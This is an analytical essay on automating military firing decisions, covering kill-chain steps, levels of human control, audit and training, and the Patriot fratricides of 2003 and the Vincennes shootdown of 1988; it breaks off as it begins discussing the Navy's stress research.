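# Automating military firing decisions: what happens to trained people, audit, feedback and responsibility

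## What a firing decision consists of and what automation changes

Automating military firing decisions means using machines, today mostly computers, for parts of the work between noticing something and firing at it. Air defence came first, and *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), a study for the US Army Research Laboratory, describes how it happened. Gun crews used to fire barrages at whatever threatened them. Missiles cost too much for that, so commanders had to choose the unit best placed to fire one or two at each attacker, and from the late 1950s electronic systems helped them choose. The Missile Minder system could recommend which unit should engage which threat. Patriot, a missile system that the US Army fielded in the early 1980s, moved some of that logic into the weapon itself. Since about 2017 armed forces have also used machine learning, meaning software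 that takes its rules from examples instead of from a programmer, to find and rank targets.

Some people think automating firing decisions reduces how many people an army needs and how skilled they must be, while others think it moves the work to different people and makes the remaining jobs harder. Breaking one firing decision into its parts helps to judge between these views.

### One aircraft, nine steps

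A firing decision, in the full sense, is the sequence from detecting something to releasing a weapon at it, including identification, approval and the option to stop. It is part of the targeting cycle, the military's process of finding, checking, approving, striking and assessing a target, which soldiers often call the kill chain. There is no single correct way to divide this cycle into steps. RUSI (2024), a London defence institute, splits the early part of drone defence into detection, classification, discrimination and cueing. This section uses nine steps: detect, locate, identify, check lawfulness, rank, assign a weapon, approve, fire and assess.

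Suppose an aircraft flies at 250 metres a second towards an air base that a missile battery defends. Radar detects the aircraft 60 kilometres away. The crew and its machines must decide whether to fire before it comes within 20 kilometres, which gives them 160 seconds.

*Detecting* the aircraft means separating its echo from those of birds, rain and hills. A stricter filter produces fewer false detections but misses more small aircraft. Software then *locates* the aircraft by joining successive echoes into a track with a position, height, speed and heading. *Identifying* it is the hard part. The battery checks whether the aircraft answers a coded radio query, matches a filed flight plan, keeps to a civil air corridor or behaves like an attacker. An error here can lead the battery to destroy an airliner or commit fratricide, a mistaken attack on its own or allied forces.

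The *lawfulness* check determines whether the battery may attack this object now. Commanders settle much of this before the aircraft appears, in rules of engagement, the orders that state when troops may use force and against what. U.S. Air Force doctrine on defending bases treats self-defence as inherent in all such rules, but the right may or may not extend to defending others, so units must check their special instructions. A change in the rules can alter the outcome even if the sensors stay the same. *Pentagon gives base commanders more control on countering drones* (Slayton, 2026) reported that American base commanders gained more authority over drones in January 2026. According to Unmanned Airspace, a trade news site, the policy changes included removing a limit at the fence line and treating unauthorised surveillance of a designated facility as a threat. A drone filming such a facility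 without authorisation can therefore now count as a threat even if it stays outside the fence.

If three tracks approach at once, the battery must *rank* them, perhaps by time to arrival. It must *assign a weapon*, which depends on the missiles left in each launcher and on whether a fighter could go and look instead. Then a person with the authority to do so may *approve*. The Lightning Press' *C-UAS Kill Chain (F2T2EA)*, a military reference text on drone defence, places another check of classification and identity immediately before that approval, so in principle the approver reconsiders what the target is rather than just countersigning the earlier answer. The battery *fires*. Finally, someone must *assess* whether the missile hit, whether the target was correctly labelled, and whether a second shot is necessary.

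Engineers can automate any of these steps and leave the others alone. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) distinguish four functions that designers can automate to different degrees: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Calling a battery "automated" is therefore imprecise, because one battery may track targets by machine and leave identification to a person, while another may automate everything except the final button press.

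### Consent, exception and the terms in between

A decision-support system is software that gathers or ranks information or recommends an action, but leaves the order to fire to a person. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) dates such systems to the 1970s, when they ran on hand-built decision trees. A current example is MetaConstellation, from the American company Palantir, which merges satellite, radar and other data and, according to the company, alerts users when conditions they have set are met. In the air-base example, a screen that lists the three tracks in order of danger is decision support.

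In supervisory control, a person monitors an automated process and intervenes in it. A battery officer does this when watching software sort tracks and stepping in if something looks odd, whereas a gunner who aims at a silhouette performs the task by hand. Hawley and colleagues reproduce a ten-level scale by the engineer Thomas Sheridan that shows the degrees of automation between these two kinds of work. At the first level, the computer offers no help. At the fifth, it carries out its suggestion if the operator approves; at the sixth, the operator has a limited time to veto it; and at the tenth, the computer acts and ignores the operator.

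The fifth rung is control by consent, where the machine acts only after a person approves. The console shows a hostile track and waits indefinitely for an answer. The sixth is control by exception, where the machine acts unless a person stops it in time. The console shows the same track but counts down from ten. The difference matters most when the officer is busy, confused or absent, because if the officer does nothing, the machine fires only under control by exception. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, gives the common shorthand of a human "in", "on" or "off" the loop, where "off" means that target selection and attack run without human involvement or oversight.

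An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. An air-defence gun in automatic mode meets this definition even if a sailor beside it could switch it off. But international forums have no agreed definition, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* on American policy. The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology's *Automation in Military Operations* (2022) reports that the British defence laboratory Dstl reserves "autonomous" for systems that use AI to determine their own course of action. By that definition, many older air-defence guns would be only automated. American definitions are also being reconsidered. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its directive on the subject, and *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the targeting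 software itself should count as a weapon system.

Which of these categories a weapon falls into often depends on its selected mode or the crew's orders rather than its hardware. A Patriot operator can hand work to the computer during a battle by switching from semi-automatic to automatic mode, and can take it back. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) points out that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously and count as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. Understanding an incident therefore requires knowing which mode the crew had selected and what their orders said about changing it, as well as which weapon they used.

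### What is left at the approval step

In the aircraft example, if software handles every step up to approval, the officer sees a hostile track on the screen, ranked first, with a launcher ready and 30 of the 160 seconds left. The officer may refuse, but the track, label and rank all come from one chain of processing. If the software mistook an airliner's echoes for a fighter's at the second step, everything on the screen is consistent with that mistake. To catch it, the officer needs a source of information that didn't pass through the same software, such as a radio call to the pilot or a line to civil air traffic control, and enough time to use it. Refusal can also only prevent a firing. If the filter at the first step discarded a real attacker as a flock of birds, the officer never receives a request for approval.

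Bode argues that a person placed at the end of the process may provide only the appearance of control, while attention drifts away from earlier stages such as data preparation. Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, illustrates this with a fictional story in *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*. Software gives a man called Christo a risk score of seven out of ten, the threshold at which it classifies people as enemy fighters. An analyst has three minutes to review the evidence, cannot read the dialect of an intercepted text message, finds the duty translator unavailable, skips part of the file and confirms. The story is not evidence of how often this happens, but it shows how the decision can shift to an earlier stage. Whoever set the threshold at seven had more influence over what happened to Christo than the analyst did.

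Another difficulty is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking or to miss what the machine does not report. For example, an officer might see the word "hostile" and not notice that the aircraft is climbing away, or might never look at a part of the radar picture where the machine has labelled nothing. Bode adds that the tendency grows under pressure and stress. Measuring how strong it is in people who approve machine recommendations requires experiments.

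Approval is still worth having, because an officer with ten minutes, an independent source and a commander who tolerates refusals can stop a wrong attack. Demands for meaningful human control (enough information, time, competence and authority to determine how force is used) amount to demands for those conditions. In Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it*, retired Lieutenant General David Deptula says the critical distinction is between AI that supports the kill chain and AI that controls it. The air-base example weakens that distinction somewhat, because the software there only supports the kill chain but still determines most of the outcome. Deptula's fuller standard, whether commanders and operators keep appropriate human judgment over the use of force, is the better test, because having a person press the button is not enough to meet it.

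### Audit and feedback

An audit is an examination of a system or its decisions by someone other than its operator. Its timing determines what it can find.

Before fielding, testers can run the battery's software against recorded flights of airliners and fighters and count the wrong labels. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) calls for realistic testing against adversaries who adapt, and for technologies and data sources that relevant personnel can audit. Senior officials must also approve most autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and before fielding. Supervised systems that defend crewed installations against sudden or massed attacks are exempt from this senior review if they engage equipment rather than people, but ordinary acquisition rules still apply. Much automatic base defence falls under the exemption. Time pressure can also reduce auditing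 before fielding. A 2026 Pentagon release on counter-drone weapons, reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, tells approval authorities to treat delay as an operational risk, asks for legal reviews generally within ten days, and requires a written rationale for any denial.

An audit during use checks whether the system in service still resembles the one that was tested. If a new airline starts flying past the base with aircraft that appear in none of the test recordings, an inspector who samples last month's "hostile" labels could notice the change. The 2023 directive provides for such monitoring, to catch changes in design or surroundings that call for new tests. After a strike, investigators can compare the log with the wreckage, the radio recordings and witnesses' accounts. No one learns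 what the target really was until this stage, and then only if the system kept a usable record. That record is also relevant to who answers for the result, and therefore to the worry about a responsibility gap, a supposed case in which a machine causes a wrong for which no person can fairly be held responsible.

Correcting an error requires a feedback loop, a route by which errors and results seen in use reach people who can change the data, the software, the training or the rules. Suppose that the battery's computer holds an outdated map of civil air corridors and therefore marks a passenger flight as suspicious. Warning the operator within seconds that the corridor data are old may save this flight. Telling the owner of the data gets the map corrected and protects the next flight. But if the software gives too much weight to corridors in general, a new map only helps until the next change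 of route. The report then has to reach the developer, who must change the code and have it tested again. An army that is good at warning operators may still be very bad at getting reports to developers. A crew that learns to ignore a false alarm has adapted to the fault, but the fault remains in every other battery that runs the same software.

### Fewer people, or other people

The argument that automation reduces the need for people and skill, and makes errors rarer, begins with the limited time people have to handle a large volume of work. No crew can work through nine steps by hand for dozens of incoming missiles, and analysts cannot read everything that sensors collect. Retired General Joseph Votel, who led US Central Command from 2016 to 2019, told Task & Purpose that his forces left much information "on the floor" because they had too few analysts. Machines also apply the same rule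 at any hour. In a 2020 British trial, one operator controlled a swarm of 20 drones. Some experts cited by the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology expect lower long-term costs, partly because fewer personnel would be needed. Countries that struggle to recruit, including Japan and the United Kingdom, have an obvious reason to hope that automation will reduce the number of people they need. If software does the identification, the operator may also need less training in it.

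The rival claim is that the work moves elsewhere and that what remains takes more skill. Parasuraman and colleagues write that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". Hawley and colleagues add that designers tend to automate what they can and leave people the rest, which may not add up to a coherent job. Watching a quiet screen is hard, and even motivated operators lose effective attention after about half an hour. Supervisors must know what the system should be doing to notice when it is doing something else. They must also be able to work by hand when it fails, a skill they cannot practise while the system runs automatically. On this view, errors move to a higher level, where one wrong setting can affect many engagements. People also have to prepare the training data, often by hand, and test and maintain the software.

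The two claims conflict less often than their supporters think, because they often count different people. In an invented example, a battery keeps three people at its consoles and needs five crews to cover all shifts, so 15 people in total. Automation cuts each crew to one person and saves ten. If the software needs 40 people elsewhere to label data, test, maintain and investigate, an army with one battery has added 30 jobs. With four batteries it breaks even, and with twenty it has saved 160 jobs. Headcount at the console fell by two-thirds in every case. Distinguishing these cases requires a count across the whole organisation, including contractors, trainers and any civilian-harm team (staff who map civilians near a target, propose less harmful options and investigate reported deaths). Even that count may mislead about cost, since software engineers are expensive; the British Ministry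 of Defence refers to an "AI pay premium".

Output figures do not show how many people worked on the targets or what each person checked. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, for example, declared under oath that American forces used AI to deploy over 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets in Iran within 96 hours, or about 21 targets an hour. Automation can also lower the error rate and still produce more mistakes, because the force makes more decisions. If a force makes 100 decisions and 2 per cent are wrong, it makes two mistakes. If automation halves the error rate but raises the number of decisions to 1,000, it makes ten. An account of errors should include both the rate and the total, along with the attackers that the system missed.

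The best evidence would compare the same mission at the same tempo, with and without the automation, and count everyone involved. Armies seldom publish such comparisons, so most of the argument rests on incidents, laboratory experiments and claims by people with a stake in the answer. Skill is the easiest part to misjudge, because a novice and an expert look much alike at a console that is working properly. The difference would show in exercises where instructors feed the system false tracks or switch it off halfway through, but not in a year of uneventful service.

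## Patriot in 2003: an automated battery and its crew

American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, killing three airmen. In both cases people had the authority to stop the missile. John Hawley, the engineering psychologist who led the 2005 Army study of automation described above, spent years working out why they had not. His reports cover training, testing and reform as well as the shootdowns.

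### The battery and its two modes

A battery has a radar, up to six launchers and a control van (Cobb, Brent and colleagues, *An Alternative Front End Analysis Strategy for Complex Systems*, 2014). Three soldiers work in the van: a tactical control officer, a tactical control assistant and a communications operator (Drzymala, Graves and colleagues, *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems*, 2019). Only the officer and the assistant deal directly with the software that runs the air battle. Above them, a battalion centre under an officer called the tactical director coordinates several batteries.

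The computer turned radar echoes into tracks and classified each one, for instance as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on a radar's own signal. The officer and the assistant were supposed to add information the radar could not supply, such as reports from outside the battery, and to apply the rules of engagement. In semi-automatic mode the system fired only if an operator approved (control by consent), while in automatic mode it fired unless an operator intervened (control by exception). An operator could also abort a missile already in flight.

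The automatic mode was an odd fit for Patriot. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, recalls a contractor's engineer telling him that the mode's firing logic came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Nearly everything on Safeguard's radar in a war would have been hostile, whereas Patriot works lower down, among friendly aircraft. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it advised units not to use automatic mode. Crews began using it in the 1991 Gulf War because semi-automatic mode was too slow and laborious against Iraq's Scud ballistic missiles. The Army was pleased with the result and kept using automatic mode after the war.

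In 2003 the batteries' job was to stop ballistic missiles. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee of outside advisers to the US Secretary of Defense, they had no assigned role against aircraft, though they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles. Both aircraft were therefore shot down in engagements that the crews' equipment presented as missile defence. According to Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, the crew had less than ten seconds to decide in the first shootdown, compared with 160 seconds for the officer in the air-base example above.

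### Two shootdowns and a close call

The first incident involved a British Tornado jet. The computer classified it as an attacking anti-radiation missile, and the battery destroyed it, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. The trade news site Breaking Defense reports that Patriot batteries were in automatic mode at the time, so the crew had to notice the mistake and halt the firing. The rules allowed the shot because it counted as self-defence.

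Commanders then wanted a second look before any launch. They left the software in automatic mode but had the batteries put their launchers on standby, so none could fire until someone returned it to ready. Later the system reported a ballistic missile, and the tactical director at the battalion centre ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." As Hawley tells it, the director only wanted to prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed Lieutenant Nathan White. The director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot in the rush.

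In a third incident, an American F-16 fired on a Patriot battery, believing it was an enemy missile site. The Defense Science Board's public summary covers the incident in one sentence and gives no cause. The incident shows that identification also failed from the air, but it supports no conclusion about Patriot crews.

The two shootdowns had several causes. The system misclassified the Tornado in a way that earlier Army tests had already revealed. For the F/A-18, Hawley has given two slightly different accounts. In 2007 he wrote that the system misclassified the jet as a ballistic missile. In 2017 he wrote that there was no missile and that electromagnetic interference had produced a false track. In that account, the interceptor, which uses its own seeker for the last part of its flight, searched for a target that did not exist and found the jet. If the later account is right, the system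 never classified the F/A-18.

The second fault was in identification signals. The Board found that Mode IV, the coded radio query then in use, "performed very poorly". It had also done so in many exercises, and the Board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. A working Mode IV might well have saved the Tornado. It would have helped the F/A-18 less, because a query to a false track could not have drawn a reply from an aircraft elsewhere.

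The Board also found that Patriot, airborne radar aircraft and Navy ships did not reliably share or match their tracks, and that a battery could be "very much alone". In some cases, even its link to its own battalion was poor. An officer who doubted the label on the screen therefore had few independent sources to check it against.

Procedure mattered most in the second shootdown. Standby seemed to prevent firing, but it was safe only if people remembered that the software was still ready to fire. Training was an issue in both cases. The Army's board of inquiry criticised Patriot units for "rote drills" and called the system too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard".

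The same board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because it judged that there was enough evidence after launch to abort the missile. Hawley thought this was hindsight. The crews in both cases had done what the Army taught them to do.

### Two firings out of eleven

American Patriot units fired in eleven engagements during the campaign, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft. The share against friendly aircraft, 18 per cent, prompted Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, to ask Hawley's laboratory for help.

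The number is correct, but it is the share of engagements that hit friendly aircraft, not a friendly pilot's risk of being hit. Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, so that risk was about one in 20,500 per flight. The share is also uncertain because there were only eleven engagements. If each is treated as an independent draw, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 2 to 52 per cent.

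The percentage of wrong engagements also depends on the mix of traffic. If Iraq had launched 900 missiles instead of nine, and the batteries had engaged them all while making the same two mistakes, the share would have fallen to about 0.2 per cent, but friendly pilots would have been no safer. The Defense Science Board had a similar point in mind when it called Patriot's largely automatic protocol a poor match for the campaign. Such a protocol makes sense under a heavy missile attack. In Iraq, however, there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile, and with so many chances for error, even a very rare fault would probably occur.

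The Board also judged the missile defence "a substantial success". Patriot engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none of them did any damage. Taking the automation away weakened that defence. After Patriot shot down the F/A-18, the Air Force withdrew the batteries' authority to fire without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Such approval often takes too long to stop a ballistic missile. In Hawley's view, the decision took Patriot out of the fight, and it was luck that no more missiles came.

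### Why Hawley expected it

Hawley drafted the first version of his 2005 study in 1992, as an unpublished paper in which he warned the Army about its use of automatic mode. After the shootdowns, a senior technical specialist on the Army's investigation told him that he had predicted everything in that paper. This is one person's opinion, but each step of the argument can be checked.

Recruits on a manual system start with easy engagements and work up to hard ones, but an automated battery handles the easy ones itself while the recruits watch. *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) draws on the psychologist Gary Klein to describe a further problem. Software that filters what appears on the screen also hides cues that experts use to recognise patterns, and novices may never learn those cues.

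The crew is left with the cases the software handles badly. Hawley calls Patriot's logic "brittle", meaning that it works poorly in unusual or ambiguous situations. To overrule the computer, an officer must know how it assigns labels, when it tends to be wrong and what else is flying nearby. An officer on a manual system needed to know less, because there was no computer's reasoning to check.

Such cases are also too rare for a crew to learn on shift. Crews need to practise them repeatedly in staged exercises, with an instructor who explains each mistake. Hawley and colleagues cite estimates that a novice needs at least 5,000 hours of practice, or about two years' full-time work, to become an entry-level expert. Other researchers put the figure at 10,000 hours. Hawley's team also compared how long different organisations took to prepare people for similar work.

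| Job | Months to qualify |
|---|---|
| US Army Patriot control officer | about 8 |
| US Army Patriot control assistant | about 9 |
| Israeli Patriot control officer | at least 31 |
| US en-route air traffic controller | 28 to 40 |

More than half of the American assistant's classroom course covered maintenance. The Israeli course dealt only with the air battle, and an Israeli officer who failed a periodic exam was automatically taken off alert duty. The American figures are estimates from conversations with specialists, and the Israeli figure includes service in a unit between courses. The team did not claim that either benchmark had found the right length of training. It also did not compare error rates, so the table shows how differently organisations valued the job but not how much better the longer-trained people were at it.

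The content of the American crews' training may matter more than how many months it lasted. Patriot units taught air battles much as they taught soldiers to set up the equipment, as a fixed series of steps with a standard for each. A soldier could pass every step and still have no idea how to fight an air battle. According to Hawley, Patriot's culture rewarded "trusting the system without question", and the Army tended to put inexperienced people in the key posts. Between the two Iraq wars, it also cut training and let its crews become less experienced. So automation had made the job require more expertise, while the Army, believing it required less, provided less.

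### Was the crew irrelevant?

Hawley concludes in *Patriot Wars* that an automated weapon with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". In an earlier article, *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), he wrote only that the combination *can* have that result. The claim means roughly that a battery is fully automated in practice, whatever its mode is called, if removing the crew would not change any firing decision.

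The Tornado shootdown fits this pattern, because the computer chose wrongly, nobody stopped it, and the outcome would have been the same with nobody in the van. But it is hard to say how much of this was due to training. An expert with under ten seconds to decide, an unreliable identification signal and a poor link to battalion might also have let the missile launch. To blame training specifically, we would need to know how a better-trained crew performed with the same information.

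The F/A-18 case fits less well. People had intervened by putting the launchers on standby, and the battery did not fire until a person gave an order. A fully automated battery with its launchers ready would presumably have fired at the false track sooner. The crews and their commanders still had real power over the weapon, but they misunderstood what the order would do. In one respect that seems worse than being irrelevant, because people who trust a procedure as a safeguard have a reason to stop looking for other safeguards.

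The nine missile engagements don't show whether crews were exercising judgment, because a thoughtful crew and a passive one would both have let them proceed. It would be more useful to know how often crews correctly overruled the computer, but neither the Board's summary nor Hawley's reports give that figure. Such cases may be hard to count, since a false track that a crew dismisses leaves no wreckage and perhaps no record.

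In 2006 the Army ran something closer to an experiment, a test of new Patriot software (Post-Deployment Build 6) meant to correct many of the faults seen in Iraq. Hawley and Mares (2007), in *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams*, report that the test unit had completed its training events without reaching the required performance. In the test, simulated fratricides were still "all-too-frequent". This suggests that new software does not make up for poor crew preparation. The test cannot show how a well-prepared crew would have performed, and Hawley complains that poor preparation makes such tests impossible to interpret, because nobody can tell the system's failings from the crew's.

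So the evidence supports the cautious version of 2011. The stronger version is also hard to reconcile with Hawley's other remarks in 2017. He says he is no longer sure what "adequately trained" means for this kind of supervision, and that it may be unreasonable to expect people to supervise complex automation reliably. If so, better training would reduce the problem without removing it, and even a well-trained crew might sometimes be a formality.

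### The case for blaming the engineering

There is also a good case that engineering faults, not the crews, were the main cause in 2003. Each chain of events began with a machine error. If the computer had classified the Tornado correctly, and the radar had not reported a missile that wasn't there, the crews' expertise would not have mattered. The Army knew from its own tests that the system confused one kind of target with another, but it neither fully corrected the software nor told the crews. Poor identification signals and weak data links were also technical faults. Blaming a lieutenant for failing to catch all this in a few seconds looks unfair, and calling the failure "automation bias" can make a design fault sound like a human weakness.

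Hawley's team partly agrees. It traced the crews' shortcomings to decisions that designers, software engineers, testers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier. The developers had assumed that operators would compensate for the known classification errors, and no test checked that assumption. Failing to test it was also an engineering failure, if engineering includes the people in the system.

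The main disagreement is about the remedy. Someone who blames the engineering will want a better classifier and better radios first. Hawley doubts that this is enough, since any classifier will meet situations its designers did not foresee. The 2006 test partly supports both sides. Fratricides still occurred in the test after wide-ranging software fixes, which counts against relying on software alone. But the conditions that led to them included dropped tracks and lost network connections, which training cannot fix.

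Neither engineering nor operator skill explains both shootdowns well. Engineering seems the better explanation for the Tornado, because the crew had so little time to use their skill. In the F/A-18 case, a director and crews who were clearly aware of the operating mode would probably have prevented the launch, even with the false track on the screen.

### What the Army changed

The most direct repair was a function called Weapon Safe, which required operators to consent explicitly before the battery engaged a track. This did what the standby trick had been meant to do, without its hidden risk. The Army had moved partway back from control by exception to control by consent.

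The Army also tested a new fire coordination centre in the battalion's command post, modelled on the combat information centres of Navy warships. If it worked, the centre would take over the firing decision from the two people in the van. More people would then see more information, but this would add a step to a decision that had to be made within seconds. Hawley noted that the Army still had to show that the centre improved decisions and could make them in time.

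Training changed less. Hawley's team and the Air Defense School ran a demonstration with soldiers from a working Patriot unit, using separate simulators, expert instructors and deliberate practice (repeated work on difficult cases with immediate correction). The results were positive, and units gained permission to acquire the simulators. But the Army did not rebuild its courses around the teaching method, which the team considered the most important part. The Army also kept routinely reassigning soldiers before they had become good at the job.

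By 2017 instructors were teaching students to question the computer's classifications, and the courses included incidents like those of 2003. Hawley thought the Army's most important change was perhaps accepting that the system could be wrong. But the courses were not much longer than before, and similar errors kept appearing in tests that departed from the script. Hawley and Mares had warned in 2007 against simply inserting the Iraq incidents into exercises. An incident is no longer a surprise once a crew has rehearsed it, and the next fault will look different.

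Progress was uneven partly because the Army followed up equipment faults more strictly than training faults. When a test found a fault in equipment, the programme manager had to produce a plan for fixing it, and an independent evaluator tracked the work. If the fault was in training, the evaluator could only inform the commands responsible, which did not have to acknowledge the problem or fix it. Hawley's review of some twenty years of Patriot assessments suggests that, as a result, reviewers who saw signs of the later problems filed them as training matters for someone else to deal with and mostly heard no more. None of those assessments mentioned the cruiser *Vincennes*, which had shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, although the Navy had spent more than ten years studying the training lessons.

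After the 2006 test, Army evaluators concluded that the new software required more of operators than the training standard provided, but the request to release the software contained little about human performance. After a later test, J. Michael Gilmore, the Pentagon's director of operational testing, reached much the same conclusion about operators. By then senior people were receiving reports of the problem, but no one had both the duty and the authority to lengthen a course or keep a trained officer in post.

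### Later crews, and the prospect of smaller ones

Cobb and colleagues reported in 2014 that the Army, when planning training, still broke the air battle into individual tasks and paid little attention to how crew members coordinate or how automation affects their understanding of events, the same weakness Hawley had found. They also cited a forecast by the Institute for Defense Analyses that operators' skills would fade quickly without use.

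In a 2019 study, Drzymala and colleagues interviewed 29 Patriot crew members, trainers and evaluators, and had them rank eight problems by how badly each could damage a mission, with eight as the worst score. An incomplete understanding of how the system works ranked worst, with an average of 6.9. Automation bias ranked second from last, at 3.0.

The low score for automation bias appears to count against Hawley. Soldiers may have learned from 2003 to trust the computer less readily. But the score may also be low because people who accept a machine's answers too easily are unlikely to notice that they do. The warrant officers who specialise in the system worried about the bias more than other soldiers did, which fits the second explanation, although the groups were too small for a statistical comparison. The top-ranked problem supports Hawley fairly directly, since he argues that supervisors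 need to understand the system better than operators need to understand a manual weapon.

The soldiers gave their lowest ranking, 2.8, to "double-hatting", where one operator both manages the system's settings and controls its fire. An army would create roughly this arrangement if it merged the officer's job with the assistant's. The low ranking is mildly encouraging for anyone who hopes software could let a battery manage with fewer people, but the soldiers were ranking dangers within the crews they knew, not judging a battery designed for one person. The study also did not measure performance under attack.

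The Army's planned successor connects radars and launchers of several kinds to one network, so that soldiers in an operations centre can control weapons they are not sitting beside. This partly addresses the isolation that the Defense Science Board criticised. But Cobb and colleagues expected it to make the soldiers' work harder, because each crew would have to watch a larger and busier area and, during a long transition, run old and new equipment side by side.

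The training figures suggest that a smaller crew could take more time to train. At the American rates of 2006, qualifying an officer and an assistant takes about 17 months of soldiers' time in total. If software let one person do both jobs, but that person needed the Israeli officer's 31 months of preparation, the number of people at the consoles would halve while the time spent qualifying them would rise by about four-fifths, not counting the extra instructors and simulators. The change could still benefit an army overall if the expert stayed in post for years, but under the assignment practices Hawley described, the expert would probably have moved on well before that.

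## Aegis warships: the Vincennes in 1988 and the Gettysburg in 2024

After 2003, the US Army tested a larger command post for Patriot, modelled on the combat information centres from which Navy warships fight. These centres hold many more people than a Patriot van. On ships with Aegis, the Navy's computerised air-defence system, those people decide whether to fire using a computer that can carry out most of the process. Two Aegis cruisers have nevertheless shot down aircraft that posed no threat. USS Vincennes destroyed an Iranian airliner in 1988, and USS Gettysburg destroyed an American fighter in 2024.

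### How the crew and the computer divide the work

Aegis connects a powerful radar to computers and missiles. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, lists Aegis's main settings.

| Setting | What the computer does | What the crew does |
|---|---|---|
| Manual identification | Tracks objects | Labels each track friendly, unknown or hostile |
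| Identification doctrines | Sends the coded radio query, labels tracks and hides suspected clutter | Chooses the rules, and can still check tracks by hand |
| Auto SM | Picks out threatening tracks and alerts the crew | Orders each shot |
| Auto-Special | Fires at tracks that meet preset conditions | Can halt an engagement |

Auto SM is control by consent and Auto-Special is control by exception. A "doctrine" is an if-then rule that the captain approves in advance. A hypothetical doctrine might treat as hostile any track that is within 40 miles, flying low and fast towards the ship, and giving no friendly reply. By approving it, the captain makes much of the firing decision before any aircraft appears. A rule that works well in the open ocean could be deadly near an airport. A badly chosen rule for hiding clutter could also remove a real attacker from the screen.

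The three most important people in an air engagement are the coordinator, who runs the air battle, the tactical action officer, who oversees the whole fight, and the captain, who makes the final decision. Other sailors identify tracks, listen for radar emissions and talk to aircraft. Kahn and colleagues note that several sailors work on identifying a track, and can do so by hand even in an automatic setting. On both the Vincennes and the Gettysburg, people decided to fire.

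### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the Vincennes was exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iran's air force also used. The cruiser's crew mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter. About seven minutes after takeoff they fired two missiles at it, killing all 290 people on board.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the official investigation, compared the crew's testimony with the ship's data recordings. Sailors had reported a military identification code associated with F-14s, but the recordings contained only a code of the kind airliners use. They had also reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship and speeding up, but the recordings showed it climbing steadily at an airliner's normal speed, inside a civil air corridor. Fogarty concluded that Aegis had worked as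 designed.

Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian, which overstates what the system did. Aegis measured the aircraft's height and speed correctly and received the right code, but military aircraft could also send that kind of code, and the crew still had to decide what the aircraft was.

The false military code probably came from another aircraft. The operator had to keep a marker on a moving target to query it, but he seems to have left the marker over the airfield, where a military aircraft on the ground could have sent the code.

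The mistake about altitude is harder to explain. The large screens in front of Captain Will Rogers showed an aircraft's position and heading but not its height. To find out whether it was climbing, a sailor had to read a number from a smaller display, remember it and compare it with the next one. Rogers relied on what people called out, and one sailor kept reporting falling altitudes. Fogarty called this "scenario fulfillment", meaning that once the sailors believed they were facing an F-14, they unconsciously distorted later information to fit that belief.

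The crew had reasons to expect an attack. Intelligence had warned of one that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, USS Stark, the year before. The airliner had left 27 minutes late, so the timetable did not help the crew identify it. Its pilots did not answer the ship's warnings, many of which went out on a military frequency they could not hear.

Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between first treating the aircraft as a possible threat and deciding to fire, far longer than the Patriot crew had in the first shootdown of 2003. The frigate USS Sides, which had no Aegis system, was tracking the same airliner, and its captain judged that it was not a threat. This suggests that better equipment was not necessary to identify the threat correctly, though the comparison is not quite fair because Sides, unlike the Vincennes, was not in the middle of a gun battle.

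The crew believed each other over the machine, which looks mostly like the reverse of automation bias. The designers share some of the blame, though, because their system measured altitude accurately but made it hard to see whether the altitude was rising or falling.

Nobody was punished. Fogarty recommended no disciplinary action, and Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci rejected a senior general's proposal to censure the officer who coordinated the air battle. In 1992 Admiral William Crowe, who was the country's top military officer in 1988, acknowledged that the Vincennes had been in Iranian waters, which the public version of the investigation had left out. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million, without admitting legal liability.

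### What the Navy learned about stress

Fogarty had also asked for research on how stress affects people aboard ships like Vincennes. In 1990 the Navy started the Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) programme. Its psychologists put Navy officers through simulated air battles, changed their training or their displays, and measured the effects. Janis Cannon-Bowers and Eduardo Salas collected the main results in *Making Decisions Under Stress* (1998).

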